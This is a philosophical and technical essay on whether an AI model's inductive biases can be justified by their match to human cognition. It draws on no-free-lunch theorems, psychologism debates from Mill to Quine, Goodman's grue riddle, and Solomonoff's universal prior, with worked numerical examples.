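# Can an AI model's inductive biases be justified by their match to human cognition?

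## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit its data. The term comes from machine learning, in which programs form rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, but it applies to people too. A child who hears a brown terrier called a "dog", and then uses the word for a white poodle but not for a brown chair, has made one of the many generalisations that the single example allowed. Philosophers have worried about this kind of step since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect past patterns to continue.

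Engineers now build systems that constantly take such steps, and they have to give those systems some preferences. Making a machine generalise as people do is appealing, partly because people are the only general-purpose learners anyone has studied at length. But human minds have a particular history and might have turned out differently, so it is an open question whether resembling them can justify a bias.

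In this usage, "bias" is a neutral term. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, and Gordon and desJardins started their survey of the field from his definition. A learner needs such a basis because any finite data fit many hypotheses that disagree about unseen cases, a problem called underdetermination. In the lecture slides *Feasibility of Learning, Extended*, Lin asks for the number that follows 1, 4, 1, 5. Three rules reproduce the sequence but give different answers. Adding the numbers two and four places back gives 2. Subtracting the number two places back from the number four places back gives 0. Repeating the number two places back, and adding one at every even position, gives 1.

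### Five labels and eight completions

In a smaller example, we can count every possible rule. Suppose each input is a string of three bits, giving eight possible inputs, and an unknown rule labels each one 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of five inputs: 0 for 000, 1 for 001, 1 for 010, 0 for 011 and 1 for 100. It must predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111. In *Feasibility of Learning*, Lin lists every possible combination of these three labels.

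There are 256 ways to label eight inputs, and 248 of them contradict at least one of the five observations. Eight remain:

| Unseen input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row contains four 0s and four 1s. Whatever three predictions a learner makes, one completion matches all three, three match exactly two, three match exactly one, and one matches none. The average is 1.5 correct out of three, the same as tossing a coin. In an exercise in the textbook *Learning From Data* by Abu-Mostafa (2012), students score an algorithm that picks whichever of two hypotheses fits the data worse, and on the unseen inputs it does exactly as well as one that picks the better fit.

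Many readers will still feel that one completion is the natural one. Column A follows the rule "label 1 when there is exactly one 1", and column B follows the rule "label 1 when the number of ones is odd". Both rules are tidy and fit all five observations equally well, so any preference between them comes from the reader.

A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities given to hypotheses before the learner sees the data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prior gives 10 per cent to the odd-number rule, 5 per cent to the exactly-one rule, and spreads the remaining 85 per cent evenly over the other 254 rules. The observations eliminate 248 rules, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, rescales the probabilities of the remaining eight to sum to one. The learner then gives a probability of about 92 per cent to the label 0 for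 101, and about 65 per cent to the label 1 for 111. If the 10 and the 5 are swapped, the second figure falls to about 35 per cent on the same data. If all 256 rules start with equal probabilities, every prediction for an unseen input stays at 50 per cent.

Bayes' rule does not determine the prior probabilities a learner starts with. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the term "Bayesian establishment view" for the position that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and orderly revision but leaves the prior open. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the difficulty either. Ten-bit inputs have 1,024 possible cases. A learner that has seen 1,000 of them still faces more than 16 million ways to label the other 24, and for each unseen case these again split evenly between the two labels.

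### The no-free-lunch theorem and its limits

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into a general result in the 1990s. In the simplest setting, with two labels, they showed that every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen examples, averaged uniformly over all possible targets, where a target is the true rule the learner is trying to find. This is the best-known no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing each on data held back from training, and also to choosing the method that does worst on that test.

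In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reject the common reading of the theorem as a proof that no learning method is better than any other. They object mainly to the averaging. Weighing all targets equally assumes that the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Nobody can learn under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. Wolpert himself disclaimed any suggestion that algorithms are equivalent in practice, but he argued that anyone who relies on a particular algorithm must justify expecting the world to suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform average, and has not done so.

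A weaker claim holds without any averaging. Any fixed procedure that takes in only data will do badly in some situation where another such procedure does well. Every learner of this kind therefore has a bias, which will fail in some situation where a different bias would succeed.

The actual world is far from the uniform average, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given piece of data. Almost all possible data are incompressible. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of many tables of ordinary data, they mostly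 got them far below the size that random labels would need.

That is good evidence that a broad preference for simplicity suits the problems people actually pose. It does less to settle disputes between particular rules. The odd-number rule and the exactly-one rule are both short, and which is shorter may depend on the language used to state them. This difficulty returns with the universal prior, which builds in the preference for simplicity. Hume's problem also remains, because the data sets that turned out to be compressible are past ones, and expecting the next one to resemble them is itself an induction.

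A reader with some statistics may object that learning theory does provide guarantees about unseen cases. It does, on a condition. Fix one rule in advance, draw N examples independently from some source, and let ν be the rule's error rate on the examples and μ its error rate on the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(|ν − μ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²N).

With 1,000 examples, the chance that the two rates differ by more than five percentage points is below 1.4 per cent, whatever the target is. But a learner chooses among rules after seeing the data, and covering M candidate rules requires multiplying this bound by M. If the candidates are all possible rules on 20-bit inputs, the bound is uninformative until there are roughly 145 million examples, although only about one million different inputs exist. The guarantee becomes useful when someone has shortened the list of candidates beforehand,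 which imposes a bias. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, therefore describes such guarantees as relative to a model, meaning a class of hypotheses. A smaller class gives a stronger assurance that the learner will get close to the best hypothesis in the class, but it doesn't ensure that this hypothesis is any good.

### Where a neural network gets its biases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the function's errors on examples. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Training still ends at one setting, and several things influence which one, even if nothing in the code is labelled a "prior".

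The first source of inductive bias is the architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts. A convolutional network, a design made for images, passes a small filter over the picture, perhaps three pixels by three, and uses the same nine weights at every position. Its designer has assumed that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, which is 1,024 weights for a small grey image of 32 by 32. If the pixels of every image are rearranged with the same shuffle, the fully connected network will learn about as well as before, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but the convolutional network will lose much of its advantage.

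Initialisation (the choice of starting weights) and the optimiser (the procedure that changes them) matter too. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and have only one training example, with the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual optimiser, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so here it moves both by the same amount. Starting from weights of (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), and the model predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0). Starting from weights of (1, 0), it reaches (1.5, 0.5), and the model predicts 1.5 for the same input. An optimiser that adjusted only the first weight would go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the model would predict 2.

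Training data belongs in a list of biases because somebody chose what to collect, even though Mitchell's definition excludes consistency with the data. If every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass, "cow-shaped" and "on grass" fit equally well, and the network's other biases determine which one it learns. If the collection included a few cows on beaches, "on grass" would no longer fit.

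In pretraining, a network learns from a large, general body of data before it is applied to the task of interest. The preferences it learns from that data then act as an inductive bias on the later task. For example, a language model that has learned to continue human text starts every new task with weights that already favour the continuations people tend to write.

Designers choose some biases, such as the convolutional filter, and systems inherit others from human data. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that researchers' own earlier learning also shapes the structures and training settings they choose, and so enters their models' biases. A bias can also go unnoticed for years. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to convolutional networks. Neighbouring "pixels" in such an image have no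 special connection, yet the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. The architecture had a general preference for simple patterns as well as the preference its designers intended. The same team found that untrained language models with random weights also favour simpler number sequences, though nobody had set out to give them that preference.

### What "matching human cognition" can mean

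A claim that a machine's biases match people's might mean that the two share a prior, that they judge similarity the same way, or that they give the same answers on new cases. A machine can match people in one of these ways without matching them in the others, and evidence for one kind of match is often weak evidence for the others.

Sharing a prior is the most demanding kind of match. Two learners with the same prior, the same data and the same way of revising beliefs will agree about every unseen case, including cases no one has thought to test. Shared similarity judgments, or representational alignment, require only that both learners find the same things alike, for example that both judge a robin to be more like a sparrow than an eagle. Learners who agree on that can still differ over how far to generalise. If they are told that robins carry a disease, one may expect it only in songbirds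 and the other in all birds. Agreement in answers is the easiest to measure because it requires only a set of questions and a score.

It is also the easiest to read too much into. In the example of the three-bit strings, each bit could stand for a lamp that is either off or lit, and the label 1 could mean that an alarm sounds. After the same five observations, a person concludes that the alarm sounds when exactly one lamp is lit, while a program learns that it sounds when an odd number of lamps are lit. An examiner then tests both on 101 and 110. Both answer "no alarm" each time, so the examiner records perfect agreement.

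Their priors still differ. Both rules fit the observations equally well, so if each learner chose the rule to which it assigned the higher probability, the two must have ranked the rules in opposite orders from the start. Their judgments of similarity can differ too. If the person compares panels by how many lamps are lit, 111 is closer to 110 than to 001. If the program's internal representation separates only odd from even, it treats 111 and 001 as the same. These differences don't affect the score until all three lamps light up, when the program predicts an alarm and the person does not.

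Testing the one remaining case in the lamp world would have revealed this disagreement. But realistic tasks have more cases than anyone can try, and psychologists can't inspect a human prior directly; they have to infer it from people's answers. Even if the program did share the person's prior, someone who found the odd-number rule more natural could still ask why the exactly-one rule deserved the higher probability. The fact that most people lean toward the exactly-one rule does not, on its face, seem like a reason to think that the alarm works that way. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the five observations or to a learner without a bias, which leaves the question of what could make one bias better justified than another.

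## What is psychologism, and what would a partial version claim?

One possible answer is that the better inductive bias is the one human minds have. That would be a form of psychologism, the view that the norms of reasoning rest on facts about how minds work. The philosopher Johann Eduard Erdmann coined the German word in 1870 as a criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), almost all German-speaking philosophers argued about it between about 1890 and 1914. The dispute was mostly about deductive logic, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. An inductive bias offers no such guarantee, so only some of the arguments keep their force when applied to it.

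### Mill's psychology of reasoning and Kant's question of right

Both sides drew on John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Mill divided logic into a science, which analyses what happens in the mind when people reason, and an art, which gives rules for reasoning well. In 1865 he wrote that logic's theoretical grounds are "wholly borrowed from Psychology". He thought even the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, was a generalisation from people's experience that belief and disbelief exclude each other. But he also held that a good inference is one that leads to truth, and that statements are about things and not our ideas of them, and he never reconciled these views with his psychological account of logic.

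Later writers tightened the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this version to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt:

1. A discipline that tells people what they ought to do must rest on a science that describes and explains.
2. Logic tells people how they ought to think.
3. Empirical psychology is the only science that could play this role for logic.
4. So logic must rest on psychology.

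The weak point is step 3. Advice on riding a horse depends on facts about what keeps a rider in the saddle, and a survey of how most riders sit would be a poor substitute for them. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology and psychologism's most thorough critic, accepted that practical rules need a theoretical basis but denied that psychology provides that basis for logic.

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant had already separated the factual question of how people acquired a concept from the question of whether they are entitled to use it. He took the distinction from lawyers, who separate what happened from what someone is entitled to. He credited John Locke with opening the way to histories of how people acquire concepts. But such a history of the concept of cause does not establish a right to use it, because people can learn from past regularities only what usually happens,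 while calling something a cause implies that its effect must follow.

Kant himself defended concepts of this kind by arguing that nothing could be an object of experience for us without them. This is a far stronger defence than saying that the concepts are common among humans, and few inductive biases could be defended this way. For example, someone who prefers the odd-number rule to the exactly-one rule still experiences the lamps and the alarm.

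### Frege's and Husserl's objections

Husserl argued that not all logical rules can rest on psychological laws, because those laws are vague and rules resting on them would be too, yet some logical rules are exact. He also argued that the laws of logic are not psychological laws, because we know them with certainty and independently of experience, whereas we know psychological laws only from experience and as more or less probable.

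His opponent Moritz Schlick answered in 1910 that one could equally well reason in the other direction. Schlick argued that since logical inferences come from mental processes and logical rules are exact, some psychological laws must be exact too. Another opponent, Gerardus Heymans, accepted the loss of certainty. He thought people could say only, for the moment, that probably all human beings reject contradictions.

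Gottlob Frege, the logician and mathematician, had a more damaging complaint:

1. Psychological laws describe the conditions under which people take a judgment to be true.
2. Whether a judgment is true does not depend on whether anyone takes it to be true.
3. So psychological laws are not laws of truth.

A rule drawn from psychology could only prescribe that people keep thinking as they already do, and we could not use it to judge whether those habits lead to truth.

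The charge of relativism was aimed above all at Benno Erdmann, a different philosopher from the one who coined the word. This Erdmann held that logical laws have only "hypothetical necessity", meaning that they bind thinkers constituted as humans now are. Husserl's argument against him went roughly as follows:

1. If logic rests on how human minds work, a species with different minds could have a different logic.
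2. The same judgment could then be true for one species and false for the other.
3. That contradicts what "true" means.
4. So logic does not rest on how human minds work.

Wilhelm Jerusalem attacked step 2 in 1905, arguing that creatures with totally different minds would share no judgments to disagree about. Dagfinn Føllesdal objected in 1958 that step 3 assumes the conclusion. Jack Meiland pointed out in 1977 that someone who thinks truth is always truth for a species can call a judgment true for humans and false for another species without contradiction. These replies block the quick refutation of relativism, though they don't make relativism attractive.

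### Which objections apply to induction?

The appeals to exactness and certainty matter much less here. No inductive rule succeeds in every possible world, so a human bias is no worse than its rivals merely because it might have misled us. Some philosophers hoped to justify induction with general assumptions about the structure of reality, but Feigl pointed out in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* that such assumptions are not truths of logic, so they need inductive support themselves.

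Frege's complaint applies in full. "Most people expect the alarm to follow the exactly-one rule" is a statement about people, and anyone who concludes from it that the alarm probably follows that rule has to explain why people's expectations are evidence about the alarm. An argument from how people generalise to how they ought to generalise needs the same kind of explanation.

Husserl argued that if the laws of logic were laws of thought, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Heymans replied that people who seem to reason badly have misunderstood the premises. That is hard to believe of a gambler who understands how a coin works but still expects tails after a run of heads. A machine that matched people in every respect would make the same prediction. We need a standard other than the match to call that prediction a mistake, so the match can't be the whole justification.

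Relativism is, if anything, a bigger problem for induction. Suppose human biases were justified simply because humans have them. Another species that favoured the odd-number rule would be equally justified, yet the two species would make opposite predictions about whether the alarm sounds when all three lamps light up. The alarm will either sound or not, and saying that it sounds "for" one species doesn't resolve the conflict.

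Another standard objection, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), is that psychologism is circular, because psychology presupposes logic and so cannot be its foundation. Husserl rejected this objection, arguing that psychologists only have to follow logical rules, not use them as premises. But psychologists discover human biases by generalising from samples of people, so they already trust some inductive bias.

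In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey accepted a circle like this and saw nothing vicious in it. He proposed to judge mental habits by whether the opinions they lead to are mostly true, and he admitted that only induction could find that out. But on Ramsey's standard, the support for a human habit comes from its results, so an equally successful habit that no human had would be equally well supported.

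### Attempts at a middle position

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap distinguished primitive psychologism, which takes logic to describe actual thinking, from "qualified psychologism", which takes logic to concern correct or rational thinking. Despite its name, qualified psychologism is not a partial version of psychologism. Carnap regarded it as mostly a leftover way of talking. The phrase "the degree of belief a rational person would have" doesn't refer to any actual person, and a logician can replace it with a relation between evidence and hypothesis.

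So the theory does not rely on facts about humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that even when Carnap justified the axioms of probability through bets, he appealed to fair odds rather than the odds people actually accept.

Human habits do enter his work at another point. In 1952 Carnap described a whole family of inductive methods. Suppose someone has drawn s balls from an urn, sᵢ of them were blue, and there are κ possible colours that the learner treats alike at the start. The probability that the next ball is blue is then

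(sᵢ + λ/κ) / (s + λ).

The number λ sets how much weight the initial equal probabilities get relative to the observed frequency. If four of six balls drawn are blue and there are three possible colours, the probability that the next ball is blue is 2/3 when λ is 0, 5/9 when λ is 3, and close to 1/3 when λ is very large. The data are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from λ, which is an inductive bias expressed as a number.

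Carnap thought that choosing an inductive method was a practical decision, like choosing an instrument for a job, and that the choice could be more or less suitable but not true or false. In 1945, however, he had presented his preferred method as a reconstruction of the inductive thinking customary in science and everyday life. A reconstruction has to fit its original, at least where the original is precise enough to compare. Carnap therefore kept psychology out of the meaning of probability statements but let human practice count as a check on the system.

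W. V. Quine was much less cautious. In 1968 he gave a lecture in Vienna titled "Epistemology Naturalized: or, The Case for Psychologism". Carnap and other philosophers had tried to reconstruct talk of physical objects out of sense experience, logic and set theory. Quine judged that this project could not prove scientific claims. He proposed to make the theory of knowledge a branch of psychology, by studying how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world.

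Willard (1989), in *The Case Against Quine's Case for Psychologism*, answers by looking at how logicians prove laws. In his own textbook, Quine proves the law that if everything has a property, then any given object has it. He considers any collection of objects and any property. If everything in the collection has the property, then the given object does too. If not everything has it, the law's "if" clause is false, which makes the conditional true. The proof uses no facts about speakers or learners. Willard challenges anyone to produce an accepted proof of a logical law that starts from psychological facts.

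This is a good reply to Quine about deduction. It has much less force against psychologism about induction, because there are no comparable proofs to examine. Nobody can demonstrate, with psychology or without it, that the exactly-one rule deserves a higher probability than the odd-number rule. (Quine treated induction separately, in an essay on natural kinds that appeals to natural selection.)

Some recent logicians have revived psychologism in a weaker form. Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024), in *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?*, regard modelling human reasoning as one of many applications of logic. In an earlier experiment, they recorded brain activity while people dealt with true, false and paradoxical sentences, and concluded that "This sentence is false" seems simply false to people. This finding about people doesn't settle whether a logician should call the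 sentence false.

Rudnicki and Łukowski also explain why a shared, evolved mental architecture could not be the source of logical laws. A regularity that merely happened to hold throughout our ancestors' history would have shaped their minds just as a necessary one would. The architecture therefore supports only claims of the form "It appears to humans that...". An inductive bias needs only regularities that continue to hold, not necessary ones, but justifying it by its match to human cognition still requires a step from how things appear to humans to how they are.

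The word "psychologism" also appears in arguments about neural networks, with a different meaning. Husserl objected to theories that reduce the ability to think of a type, such as red in general, to a history of encountering particular red things. In *On the psychologism of neurophenomenology*, Lopes argues that neural networks embody a theory of this kind, since they arrive at general categories by merging examples, and are therefore psychologistic in Husserl's sense. Yoshimi disputed this argument, and Lopes (2023) defended it in *Naturalization without associationist reduction*.

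Lopes's claim is about how a system can have general thoughts at all, and has no bearing on which generalisations are justified. By his standard, a network that learned to prefer the odd-number rule would be as psychologistic as one that learned the human preference. A program with hand-written rules might copy human preferences perfectly and not count as psychologistic.

### Three claims about human-likeness

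This report uses "partial psychologism" as a descriptive label, not the name of a school, for the view that a match to human cognition supplies some, but not all, of the justification for an inductive bias. The rest might come from simplicity or from a record of successful predictions. The view makes a difference most clearly when two biases fit the data equally well and are otherwise equal, but only one is human-like. A partial psychologist will say that the human-like bias is better justified. There are at least three reasons for saying so, and they need different kinds of support.

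The evidential claim is that human-likeness is a sign that a bias tends to lead to truth. Suppose a forager learns that one mushroom is poisonous. People would extend the warning to mushrooms with the same gills and stem, while a learner with unusual biases might extend it to every mushroom picked on a Tuesday. On the evidential claim, a machine's predictions about new mushrooms are more likely to be right if it generalises as people do.

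Some invented numbers illustrate what this requires. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate biases are reliable. If 6 of those 10 are human-like, and so are 18 of the 90 unreliable ones, then 6 of the 24 human-like biases are reliable. Learning that a bias is human-like therefore raises the chance that it is reliable from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. If only 2 of the 10 reliable biases were human-like, one in five of both the reliable and the unreliable biases would be human-like, and learning that a bias is human-like would leave the chance that it is reliable at 10 per cent.

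Such a finding would refute the evidential claim for those problems. The claim would also become uninteresting if human-like biases did well only because they were simple, and equally simple non-human biases did just as well. Someone who could measure simplicity directly would then learn nothing more from the comparison with people.

The practical claim is that human-likeness is useful because people must instruct, predict and check the system. A woman holds up a blue mug and tells a household robot to put away "things like this", meaning the mugs. A robot that sorts by shape and use will do what she wants, while one that sorts by colour will put away the blue plates and leave the white mugs on the table. Neither robot has made an error about the objects, but she can work with the first without specifying every detail, and she will notice its mistakes sooner.

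This gives her a practical reason to want the bias, but it isn't evidence that the bias leads to true beliefs about anything except her own wishes. Trials could refute the practical claim by showing that people instruct and correct a machine with non-human biases just as well, perhaps after a short explanation of how it generalises.

The strongest claim is the constitutive one, that for some questions the human way of generalising is part of what makes an answer correct. One such question seems to be whether a tall paper beaker with a lid counts as a "cup" in English. If English speakers readily extend the word to it, no further fact could show that they are all wrong.

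Meiland, defending Benno Erdmann, distinguished what a statement is about from why it is true. The laws of planetary motion do not mention gravity, although they hold because of it. Similarly, "that is a cup" is about a beaker, not anyone's mind, yet it may be true partly because of how speakers generalise. A single speaker can still get it wrong. The constitutive claim removes Frege's gap between truth and what everyone would accept, but only for the questions it covers.

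To refute the constitutive claim for a given question, one would have to show that everyone could answer it wrongly at the same time. English speakers once called whales fish. They may have been mistaken, in which case the correct use of "fish" already depended on what the animals were like, whatever speakers were inclined to say. Or the word may have covered any finned sea creature, in which case they were right and its meaning has since changed. The claim is much less secure for "fish" than for "cup".

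### If human minds had been different

A thought experiment helps to tell these claims apart. If human cognition had been different and everything else the same, would the bias people had then be justified instead?

Erdmann's critics doubted that anyone could carry out such an exercise for logic, since our own logic limits what we can think. In 1978, Remmel Nunn suggested imagining a computer whose basic rules include an error. It uses the same rules to look for errors, so it never finds this one, though an outside observer can see that a machine might have had other rules. The exercise is easier for inductive biases because we can describe an alternative, such as everyone finding the odd-number rule more natural. Nunn's computer is still a useful warning, since people who found that rule more natural could check their preference carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

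The justification for a learner's bias about the word "cup" depends on how English speakers group vessels. If they had grouped them by colour, "cup" would have referred to a different set of objects, and a learner would have been right to group by colour too. The same applies to the household robot, since a woman who grouped objects by colour would want a machine that sorted them that way.

If people had judged mushrooms by the day of the week instead of by their gills, the same mushrooms would still have been poisonous, and a machine that copied people would have been a dangerous guide. Anyone who makes the evidential claim about mushrooms therefore has to explain why human habits follow the facts about poison and would not easily have drifted away from them.

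The alarm is a harder case. If a human electrician wired the circuit, human preferences are evidence about it, because the electrician probably chose a rule that people find natural. If human minds were different, electricians would have wired different alarms, and the justified guess would have changed too. But the claim is still only evidential, because someone could open the panel and discover that everyone had guessed wrong. The constitutive claim requires both that the justification change with human minds and that people could not all be mistaken about the question at issue.

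## Can a prior be chosen without appeal to human minds?

A designer who distrusts human cognition as a standard needs another way to rank hypotheses before seeing the data. Simplicity is the usual candidate, and Goldblum and colleagues found that a preference for simple hypotheses suits ordinary data. But a hypothesis has to be stated in some language before anyone can measure its simplicity, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that how simple it looks can depend heavily on the language chosen.

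### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Goodman introduced an artificial colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before some future time T, such as midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before T.

Suppose jewellers examine 1,000 emeralds before T and find that every one is green. Every one is then also grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue have the same 1,000 instances in their favour, and neither has a counterexample. They disagree about the first emerald that someone digs up after T, which will be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. (The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour. It implies that the ones nobody observes before T are blue already.)

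The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* treat the example as a refutation of the idea that a generalisation gains support from its instances, a natural first step in a logic of induction. Almost everyone expects the next emerald to be green, so there is less room for real disagreement here than in the case of the alarm, but it is hard to explain why that expectation is the better one.

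"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a time, but the definition of "green" would also mention a time for people who grew up with "grue" and a second word, "bleen". "Bleen" describes things that are blue if somebody observes them before T and green otherwise. These people would have to define "green" as "grue if somebody observes it before T, and bleen otherwise". A textbook supplement, Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011), concludes that our way of thinking and talking partly determines which generalisations we take our experience to support.

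The same thing can happen when a program learns from a table of emeralds and always prefers the rule with the fewest conditions. If one column records whether each stone is green or blue, the shortest rule that fits is "green", and the program predicts that an emerald found after T will be green. If the column instead records whether each stone is grue or bleen, the shortest rule is "grue", and the program predicts a blue emerald. The stones and the preference for short rules are the same in both cases, so the prediction depends on which column someone chose to include.

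People can see that a stone is green without checking the date, but they need the date to tell whether it is grue. This is partly a fact about human eyes, but a spectrometer, which measures the light a stone reflects, doesn't need the date to detect green either. Green may well be easier to detect than grue for many kinds of observer. It still doesn't follow that emeralds are alike in the properties that are easy to detect, which is the point in question.

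Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it to project from observed cases to unobserved ones. People have made predictions about green things for thousands of years, but hardly ever serious ones about grue things. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman preferred the one with the better entrenched predicates.

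Goodman's answer rests almost entirely on human habit, although the habit is a public record of language use rather than a fact about how individual minds work. He thought "green" was the right category because it had become entrenched, not the other way around. Collier's *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* describes Goodman's turn towards conventionalism after he found formal methods insufficient. The method that philosophers later called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* lists among his contributions, also uses human practice as the final test. People using this method revise rules that lead to inferences they can't accept, and give up inferences that break rules they are unwilling to revise.

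Suppose another community had used "grue" and "bleen" for thousands of years. Until T, its members would call an emerald grue whenever English speakers called it green. The predictions tested by then would have succeeded equally often in both communities, so Ramsey's test, which judges mental habits by their results, would not favour either community. On Goodman's account, the other community would be right to expect the next emerald to be blue, just as English speakers would be right to expect it to be green, though it cannot be both. Goodman could accept this because he regarded inductive validity as a kind of rightness distinct from truth. But then entrenchment gives nobody a reason to think that the next emerald will be green.

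New scientific terms pose a further difficulty, since a term such as "electron" starts with no record of use. Goodman let new predicates inherit entrenchment from related older ones, so the older vocabulary strongly influences how entrenched the new predicates are. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* sharply criticizes other solutions to the riddle, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) concludes that Goodman's own solution is also inadequate.

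### A prior made from program lengths

The most ambitious attempt to avoid human categories replaces words with computer programs. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. It starts from a reference machine, a universal computer that can imitate any other computer once it has the right instructions. Observations take the form of a string of bits, x. The universal prior then gives x the weight

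M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every program that makes the reference machine print an output beginning with x. It leaves out any program whose opening part already produces x, to avoid counting the same program repeatedly. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and a twenty-bit program contributes about 1/1,000,000. M(x) is the chance that the machine would print an output beginning with x if someone fed it the results of coin tosses.

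The learner predicts the next bit by giving a 1 the weight M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Suppose 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and the learner has seen ten 0s. On one machine, the shortest program for endless 0s might be 10 bits long, and the shortest program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s might be 25. If we ignore all other programs, the odds that the next emerald is green are 2^15, or 32,768, to 1.

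On another machine these lengths could be the other way round, and the odds would favour blue. Defenders of the universal prior usually respond with the invariance theorem. If K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, measured by program length on machine U, then for any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because each machine can simulate the other. A program written for V will run on U if a translator comes first, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x. For very long strings, c is negligible compared with the string's length.

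The constant c matters when choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose c is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of ordinary text. If changing the machine lengthens the program for one hypothesis by 100 bits and leaves the other alone, the odds between them change by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30. The theorem also allows one program to become 100 bits longer and the other 100 bits shorter, which changes the odds by a factor of 2^200.

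The theorem also sets no limit on how large c can be. Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. For two fixed machines, the difference per bit shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, but if the string is fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. For any string, even one a million bits long, we can build a reference machine that prints it whenever the program starts with a 1. If the program starts with a 0, the machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is still universal, and its prior gives the chosen string a weight of at least one half.

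People who use the universal prior tend to imagine a reference machine like the programming language Python, in which "print 0 forever" is a short program and a grue-like rule is longer. But Python's designers chose its basic operations partly because people find them easy to read and use. Anyone who prefers Python to a grue-like language because it seems more natural is therefore relying on a human judgement. One could instead choose the machine with the shortest description, but measuring a description's length requires another reference machine, and one can build a machine whose own description is the shortest when measured on that machine.

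One preference for short programs does hold on every machine. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of any given length, so beyond some length every program must be improbable. This is true of any prior over all programs, even one that wasn't designed to favour simplicity. But it doesn't determine how to rank any finite set of hypotheses, so it doesn't favour green over grue.

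### When does a bad prior wash out?

Another defence is that a poor choice of machine does no lasting harm, because evidence will eventually overwhelm it. To make this precise, imagine a learner that combines the predictions of many rival predictors. Each starts with some weight, and Bayes' rule raises the weight of those that predict well. We can score everyone by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to what actually happened loses −log₂ q bits, so it loses nothing for a correct prediction made with certainty, one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter. If a rival's starting weight is w, then on every possible sequence

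learner's total loss ≤ rival's total loss − log₂ w.

The learner's regret is the difference between the two losses. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the predictors give it, so it is at least w times the rival's. A predictor's total loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, so the learner's regret is at most −log₂ w.

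If a bad choice of machine gives the best rival a starting weight of 2^−100, the learner loses at most 100 bits more than that rival. Over a million predictions, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction. Over 50 predictions, the guarantee is useless, because a learner that ignored the data and always answered "fifty-fifty" would lose only 50 bits.

The bound also measures errors in bits, not by the damage they do. Suppose a forager uses a program that gives a poisonous mushroom only a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous. The program loses about 6.6 bits for that prediction. A regret of 100 bits allows fifteen such mistakes, even if the rival would have made none.

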